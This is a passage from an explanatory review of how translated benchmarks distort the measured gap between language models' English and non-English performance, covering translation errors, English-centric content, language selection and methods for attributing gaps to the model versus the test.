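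Xu and colleagues also turned 248 of the problems into templates and filled each with new names and numbers. Gemini 2.0 Flash translated the templates, and native speakers reviewed them. The new numbers made the problems harder, which left more room for gaps between languages to appear. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 94.4% in English and 93.0% in Swahili. GPT-5, on its lowest reasoning setting, scored 92.8% in English and 87.7% in Swahili. Its gap between the two languages was 5.1 points, compared with 1.2 on the corrected MGSM, though the lower reasoning setting may account for some of the difference.

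On these new problems, four of the five commercial models in the main comparison still did worse in French than in Swahili. After what happened with MGSM, this is a reason to check the French templates again.

The largest gaps were in African languages that MGSM doesn't cover. In Twi, which is spoken in Ghana, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 70.6% on the problems with new numbers, 23.8 points below its English score. Even if the model missed every faulty problem, at least a quarter of the Twi problems would have to be faulty to explain the whole gap, which is unlikely after a review by native speakers.

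Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) repaired questions in a less biased way in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*. They wrote 100 templates in 15 languages, which native speakers translated with help from language models. They then generated 20 versions of each problem and manually reviewed every template on which Claude Opus 4.8 made a mistake. As in the MGSM correction, a question was reviewed only if a model failed it. But here a person judged whether the question was at fault, so a sound question could stay in the test even if the model kept failing it.

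The tests covered only open models, and the gap between languages remained. A language's resources were measured by the number of its pages in Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. Models had roughly twice the odds of answering correctly in a language one standard deviation higher on this measure (on a logarithmic scale). A model with 32 billion parameters did about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion did in English. The effect of resources was weaker in larger models and in models that reasoned before answering. This fits the results on the corrected MGSM, where the gap almost vanished for the strongest models but not for the smaller ones.

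Some of the gap in these results may still come from answer formatting. Enevoldsen and colleagues told models to put the final number in a box, using a standard typesetting command, and counted any reply without a readable answer as wrong. Models followed the instruction in 94.5% of replies in German but only 77.1% in Marathi. The team considers following the instruction part of the task, which is reasonable, since a model that ignores instructions in Marathi is less useful to Marathi speakers, but it means the scores measure more than mathematics. Subtracting the difference in these rates from the gap in scores wouldn't isolate the mathematical gap, because many of the replies without a box were probably wrong anyway.

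A harder test doesn't necessarily make gaps between languages easier to see. For *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026), native speakers checked translations of 500 problems, from school to olympiad level, into 18 languages with less support from language technology. Across 27 models, the average gap between four high-resource languages and these 18 was only 2.15 points, and the largest was 4.86, in Chuvash and Amharic. GPT-5.4 averaged 16.2% in the four high-resource languages and 15.7% in the other 18.

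But most scores were close to the bottom of the scale, which left little room for a gap between the language groups. The team limited replies to 2,000 tokens, and many models reached the limit before finishing their reasoning. Only about a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies contained an answer in the required form. The scoring also gives each of the four difficulty levels twice the weight of the level below, so a model that solved only the easiest problems, and all of them, would get 6.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 6.3% in the high-resource languages and 6.1% in the others, so it may have been solving little beyond the easiest problems in either group of languages.

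Hämmerl and colleagues also found faults in PolyMath, the benchmark they took the problems from. Some of its English answers were wrong, and some of its versions in other languages had translation errors.

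## Can translated tests hide a gap instead of creating one?

Faulty translations and misread answers make a model look worse in other languages than it is, but a translated test can also make it look better. The questions still cover topics the English author chose, which may be the ones the model knows best. The translation may also keep English phrasing that suits a model trained mostly on English. Developers also test mostly in languages with plenty of text, where models do well.

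The choice of languages has the clearest effect. English content can raise or lower a score substantially, but there is little evidence that English phrasing adds more than a few points.

### English topics in other languages

*On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (Choenni, Rajaee et al., 2024) repeats an example from earlier research, in which language models could handle the saying "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree" but failed on an Indonesian equivalent, "Bamboo shoots are not far from the clump". An Indonesian test translated from English would include the saying about the apple but not the one about bamboo.

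To measure how much such content matters, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) built *MultiLoKo*, a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, including English. For each language, they took passages from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages and discarded globally known topics such as YouTube. Native speakers wrote 500 questions about the remaining passages, each with one short answer. Two other people answered every question, and the team dropped any question where either person disagreed with the recorded answer. Human translators and Google Translate each translated the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the other languages' questions into English.

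Eleven models, now about two years old, answered half of the questions. A reply counted as correct only if it exactly matched a recorded answer. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 34.4%, and its scores in its best and worst languages differed by 34.8 points.

Each model therefore had two scores in a language such as Bengali, one on questions that Bengali speakers wrote and one on translated English questions. Hupkes and Bogoychev call the difference the locality effect, but they define its sign in opposite ways. In a table and a figure caption, a positive number means that the model did better on the local questions, so a translated test would underestimate the model. The main text reverses the definition, so a positive number there means that a translated test would overestimate the model.

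For GPT-4o, the effect ranged from −22 to +14 points. If the table is right, GPT-4o scored 22 points higher on the translated questions in one language and 14 points lower in another. If the main text is right, it scored 14 points higher in one and 22 points lower in another. Either way, a translated test would have overestimated GPT-4o in one language and underestimated it in another, each by at least 14 points. The effect averaged only 0.35 points over the 30 languages.

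The topics explain only part of this. Different people wrote the questions in each language, and some may have written easier ones. Tagalog had the second-highest average score, which Hupkes and Bogoychev attribute to simpler questions. The English questions were also about local topics, such as people known mainly in English-speaking countries. MMLU contains plenty of mathematics and science, so the effect there is probably smaller.

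#### The same question in two languages

Asking the same local questions in both English and the local language avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. Models usually do better in English, but on these questions Llama 3.1 405B scored 6.4 points higher in the local language, Gemini 2.0 Flash 6.1 points higher, and GPT-4o 3.1 points higher. The more recent *CulturALL* found a similar advantage for the original language. Of the local questions that Gemini answered correctly in at least one language, it answered only 46% correctly in both.

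English content can also make a gap look too large, perhaps because models seem to carry facts from one language to another rather badly. A translated question may ask in Bengali about something the model learned from English text. If the model fails, it loses a point in Bengali on a topic that Bengali speakers may rarely ask about.

Models generally did better when questions were in the local language, but Bengali was an exception. The Bengali questions ranked 26th easiest when asked in Bengali but fourth easiest in English translation. This suggests that the models' weak Bengali lowered their scores more than the difficulty of the questions did.

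#### Human and machine translations

Hupkes and Bogoychev also compared human translations of the English questions with Google's. Every model averaged lower on Google's, by 0.4 to 5.8 points, or 2% to 34% of its score on the human translations. They suspect poor translation made some questions unanswerable. Exact matching may have made the drop larger, since a model gets no credit if it spells a name differently from Google's translation of the recorded answer.

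The drop varied by language. In individual languages, a model's score with Google's translation could be up to 22.4 points lower or 10.4 points higher. Averaged over the models, scores rose in Russian, Swedish and Urdu. Google's Urdu translation had also beaten the human one on XNLI.

### Choosing a model or choosing a language

The eleven models ranked in the same order on local and translated questions, and in almost the same order on human and machine translations. The ranking of languages by difficulty was less stable. Its correlation between local and translated questions was 0.78 for the models' average scores and ranged from 0.45 to 0.88 for individual models. A developer could therefore use a translated test to choose the best model on average, but might pick the wrong languages to improve.

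Rankings within a single language can change more. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages, using both MMLU questions translated by DeepL and tests written in those languages. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two tests put every pair of models in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

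Strong models tend to do well on every test, so the team also asked whether the translated score was useful beyond that. They first predicted each model's score on the local test from its size and its score on Belebele, a reading test, in the same language. Then they added the translated MMLU score to the prediction:

local score = *α* + *β*₁ log(size) + *β*₂ (Belebele score) + *β*₃ (translated MMLU score)

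The last column shows how much more of the variation between models this explained.

| Test written in the language | Kendall's tau | Extra variation explained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 12.8 |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| Lithuanian exams (INCLUDE) | 0.87 | 7.6 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4.1 |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.9 |
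| Estonian exams (INCLUDE) | 0.72 | 5.9 |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5 (not significant) |

A tau of 0.89 means that the two tests rank about 95% of pairs of models in the same order, while a tau of 0.51 means they do so for about three quarters. Translated MMLU works well as a substitute for Swedish entrance exams, which cover similar subjects, but it is a much weaker guide to which model is better at answering questions about Sweden.

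However, the Swedish facts test was also the only one where models had to write their own answers, so the study can't separate the effect of format from that of content. The Danish tests are more informative because they are multiple-choice and almost entirely about Denmark. They ranked models much as translated MMLU did, but the translated score added almost nothing to the prediction, so most of the agreement probably reflects the models' general strength. Belebele, which the team used to control for language skill, is itself translated from English, so the control may already include some effects of translation.

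Even perfect agreement between rankings wouldn't rule out a hidden gap, because every model could score 20 points lower on local questions without changing the ranking.

### Does English phrasing help?

A translation can be correct and still sound like English, which might help a model that learned mostly from English text. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, tried to separate this help from the harm done by errors, using tests translated into Chinese. They start from a simple sum:

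score on the translated test − score on the same questions in natural Chinese = help from English phrasing + effect of translation errors

Translation errors normally lower scores. Nobody has perfectly natural Chinese versions of the same questions, so the team used four indirect methods to estimate how much translation helps scores.

Their main estimate comes from back-translation. A DeepSeek model translated 228 questions from the Chinese MMMLU and 100 from the Chinese Belebele back into English. Three OpenAI models then answered both the original English questions and the back-translated ones. After the team removed poor back-translations, the models scored 2.2 points higher on the original English (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.4). One of the three, GPT-5.4 mini, often returned no readable answer. Without it, the difference was 1.5 points and the interval included zero.

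This is a weak measure of how much English phrasing helps in Chinese. Errors from the round trip also lower the score, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. The method could also miss the help completely. If the translations into Chinese and back into English both kept all the helpful phrasing, the two scores would be equal no matter how much it had helped.

The team also compared MMMLU in Chinese with the Chinese part of INCLUDE, whose questions come from local exams. The three OpenAI models scored between 0.2 and 2.9 points higher on the translated test, differences too small to distinguish from zero. DeepSeek's model scored 7.8 points lower on it, and Alibaba's Qwen-max scored 12.5 points lower. The translated test may underestimate these two models' Chinese, or they may just be good at Chinese exam material.

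The third estimate used too few questions to be useful. A language model rated how visible the English phrasing was in 30 questions, as a test of whether the ratings predicted the loss from back-translation. Of the 26 questions with complete ratings, 25 showed no loss.

In the most direct test, a DeepSeek model rewrote 119 of the translated MMMLU questions in more natural Chinese without changing their content. If English phrasing helps models, this should lower their scores. Instead, the average score over five models rose by 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1. Two people then checked 50 of the rewrites, and on the 46 that both accepted, the gain was 0.9 points.

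Lin and colleagues report a much larger gain, 10.3 points, on questions they describe as having a lot of English residue, and a loss of 1.5 points on those with little. But they chose these groups by the models' answers, not by the phrasing. The first group contains questions that all three OpenAI models answered correctly in English but at least one got wrong in Chinese. The second contains questions that all three answered correctly in both languages. Any rewording changes some answers, so for these models the first group had more room to improve and the second could only get worse. The correction of the mathematics test MGSM had a similar selection problem.

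The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. A positive number in the back-translation test suggests that English phrasing helps, while a positive number in the rewriting test suggests that it hurts. The samples are also small, and the effects of errors, content and phrasing are hard to separate. In Chinese, English phrasing probably helps by no more than a few points on average, and it could hurt.

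There is better evidence that phrasing matters when developers train a model on translated text, as in the Finnish experiment.

### The languages that tests leave out

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) surveyed 2,024 studies and found that high-resource languages dominate multilingual tests. English was still the most common language even though the survey excluded English-only tests. Averaging scores over the tested languages may make a model look better than it is for most languages.

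Belebele, which covers 122 language variants, shows how large this effect can be. In 2023, Bandarkar and colleagues reported that Llama 2 Chat 70B scored 78.8% in English, 72.2% in French, 69.4% in German and 68.4% in Spanish. A developer who tested only these languages would have found gaps of 7 to 10 points from English. But the model's average over 91 languages was 44.0%, almost 35 points below English.

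Poor translation probably doesn't explain most of those low scores. When the team machine-translated the questions into English, the average rose to 57.1%, and scores rose by over 20 points in nearly all low-resource languages. The human translations must have kept enough information for the model to answer many more questions than it did.

Choenni and colleagues studied the same problem with more languages, using NLLB to translate four tests into up to 198. They gave the tests to three multilingual models, XLM-R, BLOOMz and Aya-101, and counted a language as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. They then compared the models' results on the low-resource languages in the original tests with their results on all the low-resource languages in the translated tests, using NLLB's translations for both.

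| Model and test | Low-resource languages in the original test (%) | All translated low-resource languages (%) | Extra ruined questions that would explain the difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, XNLI (entailment) | 74.4 | 71.9 | 6 |
| XLM-R, XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.1 | 69.9 | 17 |
| XLM-R, XCOPA (causes and effects) | 66.4 | 61.7 | 29 |
| BLOOMz, XStoryCloze | 79.4 | 64.5 | 51 |
| BLOOMz, XCOPA | 63.0 | 54.3 | 67 |
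| Aya-101, XCOPA | 82.8 | 79.8 | 9 |
| Aya-101, XStoryCloze | 85.5 | 86.4 | – |

Choenni and colleagues conclude that the usual selection of languages leads researchers to overestimate models' ability in low-resource languages. This holds for XLM-R and BLOOMz, but Aya-101 did slightly better on XStoryCloze in the wider set of languages.

Bad translations could produce the same pattern. NLLB is probably worse in languages that have no human-translated test, since these tend to have even less text. The last column of the table roughly estimates how bad the translations would have to be. The estimate assumes that a model is equally able in both sets of languages and can only guess on a question ruined by translation, getting a third of these right on XNLI and half on the other tests.

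Translation errors could explain XLM-R's drop on XNLI if they ruined an extra 6% of the questions. This is quite plausible because, judging by the native speakers' labels, Google's Hindi and Urdu translations may have ruined more than that. The drops for BLOOMz are harder to explain this way because translation would have to ruin at least half of the questions, though NLLB may be that bad in a few languages.

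Choenni and colleagues checked NLLB against human translations and found an average difference of only 2.6 points. But they could do this only in languages that already had human-translated tests, where NLLB probably translates better. Even among these languages, Aya-101 scored 8 points lower on NLLB's Basque and Burmese translations of XStoryCloze than on the human ones. The check is therefore weak evidence about the languages that matter most for their conclusion.

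Scores in these languages can also be misleadingly high. In languages absent from its pretraining data, XLM-R averaged 18 points above chance on XNLI and 29 on the paraphrase test PAWS-X. A much simpler neural network did about as well as the multilingual models in some languages, such as Turkish. A model may therefore need only a limited grasp of a language to score well above chance, perhaps from names and words that language shares with others the model was trained on.

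### Solving problems without writing well

A translated test can also hide a weakness by requiring very little writing. To solve a mathematics problem in Korean, a model only has to understand a short question and return a number, and it can reason in English.

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, compared such tests with a task that depends more on language. A model translates an English text into another language and back, and a second model checks how much of the meaning survived. They ranked three open models, each with and without extended reasoning, on this task and on two common tests, INCLUDE and MT-AIME24 (translated competition mathematics). They compared the results with English tests of the same skills and with user ratings from LMArena, where people compare models' replies.

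| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Translated mathematics and English mathematics | 0.94 |
| Translated mathematics and user ratings | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE and an English knowledge exam | 0.83 |
| INCLUDE and user ratings | −0.26 |
| Round-trip translation and user ratings | 0.94 |

The translated mathematics test ranks models almost exactly as an English one does, so it adds little information about which models are better in other languages. Models with extended reasoning did much better on the test, but users often rated them no higher.

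These correlations come from only six model versions, so 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent versions, and neither negative correlation is distinguishable from zero. The comparison of round-trip scores with user ratings covers just seven languages, all with plenty of text, including French and Chinese.

INCLUDE's questions aren't translated, yet it also fails to match user ratings, so translation isn't the only reason for the mismatch. Skorobogat and colleagues found that most of a large Qwen model's mistakes were errors of reasoning or missing facts, not misunderstood questions. User ratings are also an imperfect standard, since people may prefer a fluent reply to a correct one.

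*Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) seems to report the opposite, but it compares languages, while Skorobogat and colleagues compared models. In 14 models of up to 72 billion parameters, translation quality closely tracked scores on nine other tests. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the typical correlation was about 0.9, and a correlation for a single model has to be calculated across languages. A model may do badly at every task in the languages it translates badly, even if the model that is best at mathematics isn't the best at writing.

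The weakness in writing is much larger in low-resource languages. In their full benchmark, Skorobogat and colleagues had models translate 200 English texts through chains of four languages and then back into English. Gemini 3 Flash produced an acceptable result for 97.0% of texts in the high-resource chains and 59.2% in the African and South American ones. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp without extended reasoning, the figures were 81.3% and 1.0%.

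One bad translation can ruin a whole chain, so the score doesn't show which language failed. The African chain runs from Swahili through Arabic and Hausa to Amharic, and a model that lacked only Amharic would still fail nearly every text. The team had no user ratings for these chains, so it is unclear whether round-trip scores predict them. Even so, a model that produces unusable text in a language could still pick the right option on a multiple-choice test in that language.

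### When errors and English content cancel out

Translation errors and English content can affect the same score in opposite directions:

measured gap = difference in ability + points lost to translation errors − points gained from English content and phrasing

Suppose a model scores 10 points lower in Swahili than in English on well-constructed questions about what speakers of each language want to know. A translated test raises its Swahili score by 8 points because the questions cover topics it knows from English. Translation errors then lower that score by 3 points, about what Thellmann and colleagues' study of such errors would suggest. The measured gap is 10 − 8 + 3 = 5 points.

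If the developer now corrects all the translation errors, the gap falls to 2 points. The test is now fairer to the model, but the result is further from the 10-point difference that Swahili speakers would notice. A small gap on a translated test therefore doesn't prove parity, even if the translation is perfect.

The size of each effect depends on the test. School mathematics involves little local knowledge, so English content probably hides less of a gap on MGSM than it would on a history exam. The nearly equal scores of the strongest models on the corrected version are good evidence that they can solve school problems in Swahili, but the test doesn't check whether they know about Tanzania or can write a clear letter in Swahili.

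## How much of a gap belongs to the model itself?

If a model scores 16 points lower in Swahili than in English, the scores alone don't show how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the translation. To estimate the split, researchers test the same model on versions of the questions that differ in only one respect, such as the language of a passage.

Such tests suggest that a large gap in a low-resource language comes mostly from the model. Small gaps in languages such as German and Portuguese are harder to attribute, because flaws in the test or the scoring could also cause them.

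### Splitting a gap into five causes

The most complete method comes from the 2023 paper by Artetxe and colleagues. It needs an English dataset for the task, a translation system (they used NLLB), a multilingual model (XLM-R) and a similar English-only model (RoBERTa).

They machine-translated the English training and test sets into a target language and then back into English, which gave them three versions of each set: original, translated and back-translated. They trained and tested the multilingual model on different combinations of these versions. In the table, A(orig, back) is the multilingual model's accuracy after training on original English and testing on back-translated English, and the other terms follow the same pattern. M is the accuracy of the English-only model.

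The scores in the last column are invented. The English-only model scores 91% on original English. The multilingual model scores:

- 88% when trained and tested on original English
- 82% when trained and tested on back-translated text
- 78% when trained on original English and tested on back-translated text
- 79% when trained and tested on text in the target language
- 75% when trained on original English and tested on text in the target language

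| Cause | Formula | Invented example (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information lost in translation | [A(orig, orig) − A(back, back)] ÷ 2 | (88 − 82) ÷ 2 = 3 |
| Distribution shift | [A(back, back) − A(orig, back)] ÷ 2 | (82 − 78) ÷ 2 = 2 |
| Source representation quality | M(orig, orig) − A(orig, orig) | 91 − 88 = 3 |
| Target representation quality | A(orig, orig) − A(trans, trans) − information lost | 88 − 79 − 3 = 6 |
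| Misalignment | A(trans, trans) − A(orig, trans) − distribution shift | 79 − 75 − 2 = 2 |

When a model is trained and tested on back-translated text, the training and test data match, so its lower score should reflect only what was lost in translation. The formula halves this drop because the text was translated twice, out of English and back. Distribution shift is the drop in score caused by training on original text and testing on translated text.

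Representation quality is how well a model's internal encoding of a language supports the task. A multilingual model usually encodes English worse than an English-only model does, and most other languages worse than English. Misalignment is a model's failure to apply in one language what it learned in another.

In the example, the multilingual model in the target language scores 16 points below the English-only model in English. Translating the test accounts for 5 of these points and the multilingual model for 11. If the evaluator compares the multilingual model only with its own English score, the gap is 88 − 75 = 13 points. The model's share is then 8, because this comparison excludes the 3 points by which it trails the English-only model in English.

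The five numbers add up to the full gap whatever the scores, because the terms cancel. Their sum is therefore no evidence that the split is right.

The causes that matter depend on the method:

- **Translate-test** suffers from lost information and distribution shift, but not from the multilingual model's weaknesses, because an English-only model answers the questions.
- **Zero-shot transfer** suffers from weak representations of both languages and from misalignment.
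- **Translate-train** avoids misalignment, because the model learns and is tested in the same language. It keeps both representation losses and adds distribution shift, which here includes the effect of errors in the translated training data.

If the questions in the example had originally been written in the target language, translate-test would lose 5 points and the other two methods would lose 11 each. Zero-shot transfer loses 16 points in the table because the test questions were translated.

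### Weak representations in low-resource languages

Artetxe and colleagues applied the formulas to six tasks and 15 languages. Five were high-resource languages related to English, such as German, five were high-resource but unrelated to English, such as Turkish and Japanese, and five were low-resource and unrelated, including Malagasy, Oromo and Odia.

The loss from weak target-language representations was much larger in the unrelated languages, and largest in the low-resource ones. Misalignment was small on most tasks. XLM-R could usually transfer a task from English, but its representations of Malagasy and Odia were too weak for it to do the task well.

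Translation also did more damage in distant and low-resource languages, so the parts of the gap due to translation and to the model tend to grow together. Most of this damage came from lost information. Distribution shift mattered most on the entailment test XNLI, where training on back-translated English had also helped most.

The split also depended on the task. Weak representations hurt XLM-R's performance a lot on story endings and science questions but hardly at all on review ratings, so a developer could find that the model itself causes a large gap on one task and almost none on another in the same language.

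### How far to trust the split

The weakest assumption is that both translation steps lose the same amount. In the invented example, the round trip lowers the score by 10 points. The model would account for 6 points of the 16-point gap if translating out of English caused the whole loss, and for all 16 if translating back did.

Translation systems usually write better English than Odia, so halving the loss probably attributes too little of the gap to translation in low-resource languages. Translating back into English can also undo an error that a model reading the Odia text would face. However, a model may learn the task less well from back-translated examples, and the formula counts that as lost information.

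The method also covers only the team's own machine translations of English tests. It doesn't measure the damage in a benchmark's official translation, or how translated questions differ from questions that speakers of the language would write. The paper acknowledges that measuring those differences would take original questions in each language.

XLM-R and RoBERTa date from 2019 and had to learn each task from a training set. Direct prompting involves no such training, so A(back, back) has no counterpart. But adding the first two formulas makes that term cancel:

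loss from translation = [A(orig, orig) − A(orig, back)] ÷ 2

An evaluator can therefore estimate the total share of the gap that comes from translation by giving a model the original English questions and then the back-translated ones, and halving the drop in score. This needs no training, but it still assumes that translation loses as much in one direction as in the other.

In Agrawal and colleagues' XNLI results, XLM-R scored 10.3 points lower on Google's Swahili translation than on the original English, and 3.8 points lower on English that Google had translated into Swahili and back. If each direction of translation caused half of the 3.8-point loss, 8.4 points of the Swahili gap belong to the model. If translation into Swahili caused all of it, the model's share would still be 6.5 points, though it could be lower if translating back into English repaired some of the damage.

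### Changing only the language of the passage

Another approach is to translate less of the test. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) changed only the language of the passage the model read. The questions, recorded answers and models' replies were always in English, so neither a mistranslated question nor a model's poor written Quechua could affect the score.

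The passages were 150 articles from the online library of Jehovah's Witnesses, whose translators work from English into many languages that other publishers ignore. The study used English, Portuguese as a high-resource comparison, and 16 other languages, including Icelandic, Swahili, Aymara and Fon. Five models each read whole articles and answered questions about them.

The main result covers open questions that require inference, synthesis or interpretation. The team scored these with F1, the measure of shared words, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.456 with English passages and 0.395 with Portuguese ones. The gap between English and the 16 other languages was 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.072 to 0.084), or about 17% of the English score.

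| Model | Gap between English and the 16 languages | Part of the gap beyond Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.062 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.063 | 0.009 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.078 | 0.019 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.084 | 0.022 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.101 | 0.022 |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score, 0.489, but also the largest gap, so a good result in English didn't guarantee a small loss in other languages.

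Most of the gap already appears in Portuguese, which is surprising for a language with so much text. The scoring may be part of the reason, because the recorded answers were based on the English article. A model that reads that article can copy its words, while a model that reads the Portuguese version has to find the English words itself and loses credit if it chooses a good synonym.

The results by type of question fit this explanation. The gap was largest, at 0.242, on questions about a detail stated in the text, where copying helps most. It was only 0.024 on the simplest questions, which ask the model to verify a statement and are scored as right or wrong, though lucky guesses also narrow the gap there. Measures that allow for paraphrase reduced the penalty for wording but didn't remove the differences between languages.

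If wording lowers scores by about the same amount in every language, the loss in excess of the Portuguese loss is a better guide to weak comprehension. This excess averaged 0.016, with an interval from 0.013 to 0.020, and reached 0.059 in Ayacucho Quechua, 0.048 in Aymara and 0.043 in Fon. Models did slightly better with Swahili passages than with Portuguese ones. Subtracting the Portuguese loss also removes any real weakness in Portuguese, so these figures may be too low.

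The gaps also look small because the models could answer many questions without reading the passage. da Silva and Eicher gave four of the models 36 questions with no passage, and they still scored 0.285 on average. Adding the passage in English raised the score by 0.147 and in Portuguese by 0.087, but in Aymara it added only 0.026 and in Fon almost nothing (0.006). The sample is small, and the instructions also differed. Models could use their own knowledge when they had no passage, but had to rely on the text when they had one.

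The gap doesn't seem to come from the length of the articles. On a subset of 40, giving models only the relevant paragraphs widened it from 0.118 to 0.146. It also appeared on passages from FLORES-200, the collection behind the reading test Belebele. On those passages, three of the models had an average gap of 0.136 and a gap of 0.300 in Fon. The questions were different, so the gap sizes aren't comparable, but the languages ranked in a similar order.

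Human raters saw a difference too. When they compared two replies by the same model to the same question, they preferred the one based on the higher-resource language in 61.6% of 138 clear choices. They often disagreed with each other when rating single replies, so this result is better evidence for the direction of the gap than for its size.

The passages are translations, so translation quality can still affect the result. The team checked that the translations were complete and looked at samples in the lowest-resource languages. But if the Fon translations were worse than the Portuguese ones, any resulting drop in the model's score would look like weak comprehension of Fon.

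### Misreading the question or failing to solve it

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In current open models these steps are overwhelmingly in English, even when the question isn't, according to *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026). A wrong answer to a Swahili problem could therefore come from misreading the Swahili, from faulty reasoning in English, or from an error in the final reply.

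In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) intervened at two points to separate these causes. They removed misreading by starting the model's reasoning with the original English question, and they removed slips in the final reply by taking the answer from the reasoning instead. They attributed the remaining gap to reasoning.

The two interventions can overlap, so the team averaged the effect of each one with and without the other. If S₀ is the score with no intervention, S_U the score with the English question, S_T the score with the answer taken from the reasoning, and S_UT the score with both, then

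understanding = ½ [(S_U − S₀) + (S_UT − S_T)]

final reply = ½ [(S_T − S₀) + (S_UT − S_U)]

reasoning = gap − understanding − final reply.

On the easiest level of PolyMath, a translated mathematics test, the open model Qwen3-4B scored 96.5% in English and 29.3% in Swahili. The Swahili score rose to 88.0% when the model was given the English question, to 31.7% when the answer was taken from its reasoning instead of the final reply, and to 90.1% with both changes. Of the 67-point gap, the formulas assign about 59 points to understanding, 6 to reasoning and 2 to the final reply.

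| Model | English (%) | Swahili (%) | Swahili, with the English question supplied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 | 7.2 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5 | 29.3 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 61.3 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.2 | 73.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 96.0 | 78.7 | 88.8 |

Harder problems gave a similar result. On competition mathematics, giving Qwen3-4B the English question raised its Swahili score from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to its English score of 53.9%. Kang and colleagues conclude that failures of understanding cause most of the gap.

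However, supplying the English question also repairs any mistake in the Swahili translation, and the formulas count that repair as understanding. Another experiment helps separate the two effects. The team had GPT-4.1 translate the Swahili questions into English and supplied those translations instead. GPT-4.1 saw only the Swahili, so it shouldn't have been able to restore anything lost in the Swahili translation unless it guessed or remembered the original. Qwen3-4B then scored 85.3%, nearly as high as with the original English. The Swahili text must therefore have contained almost everything the model needed, so the failure was the model's own.

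The case is weaker in Telugu, where GPT-4.1's translations raised the score from 69.9% to 80.5% and the original English raised it to 87.7%. Up to 7 of the 18 points gained with the original English may reflect faults in the Telugu questions or in GPT-4.1's reading of them.

It is weaker still for GPT OSS 20B. Averaged over ten languages, GPT-4.1's translations left the model's score almost unchanged, at 87.9% against 88.0%, while the original English raised it to 90.4%. Some of what counts as poor understanding under the formulas may be damage done when the test was translated.

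The share assigned to reasoning has a similar problem. With the English question supplied, all five models still scored 3 to 11 points lower in German than in English. For Qwen3-4B, the formulas assign most of the German gap to reasoning. But the model had the English question and reasoned in English, so it is hard to see why its reasoning would be worse. German number formats in the final reply aren't the cause either, since taking the answer from the reasoning hardly helped. Errors in the German questions are a more likely cause. PolyMath shares math problems with MGSM, whose German version changed the meaning in several places, and a model given both the English and German versions may follow the German one.

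Other research finds more problems after the reading stage, particularly when models reason in a language other than English. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) found that mistakes in applying concepts made up 14% of errors on Telugu questions when the model reasoned in English and 28% when it reasoned in Telugu. On Latvian questions, about 34% of errors were comprehension errors whether the model reasoned in English or Latvian. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English, but sometimes mistranslate a question that they would probably have understood if they had reasoned in its language.

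*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) seems to contradict Kang and colleagues. It tested models on questions that require combining two documents, and scores mostly fell when a document was in a different language from the question. Most errors were wrong facts or imprecise answers, which the paper attributes to reasoning rather than to translating the final answer. But a model that misreads a document will also get its facts wrong, so these errors could also come from misunderstanding the documents.

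Accuracy can also understate a model's weakness. In *Beg to Differ* (2025), accuracy fell from 80% in high-resource languages to 70% in low-resource ones, while mismatches between models' reasoning and their answers more than doubled. Mismatches also occurred when the answer was correct, so a model can earn a point with reasoning that doesn't support its answer.

### Knowing a fact but recalling it unreliably

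On factual questions, a model may know the answer but recall it less reliably in some languages. Piratla, Jain and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (2025), using questions based on Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. They asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each question in that language and in others, and collected ten answers each time.

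For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 1992 when asked in Hindi what year the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established. In other languages its answers varied much more, but they centred on about the same year. If the model had been unable to connect the question with what it had learned in Hindi, its guesses should have centred on a different year.

Combining ten answers brought results in different languages closer together. The combined answers agreed across languages on about 90% of the Wikipedia questions and about 95% of the questions in a version of MMLU that mixes languages within a question. Piratla and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from greater variation, not missing knowledge.

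This probably overstates the role of variation, because the percentages include questions on which the single answers already agreed. If single answers in two languages differ on 15% of questions and combined answers differ on 5%, the combined answers agree on 95%, but variation explains only two thirds of the original disagreement.

Names seem to cause much of the gap. When the team kept the names in a question as they were written in the source language, 60% to 70% of the gap disappeared for Gemini 2.0 models. This is a weakness in the model rather than a fault in the translated questions, because a Hebrew speaker would normally write an Indian name in Hebrew letters, and a model that fails to recognise it serves that speaker worse. Unreliable recall also serves users worse, since most people ask a question only once.

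### Questions that began in another language

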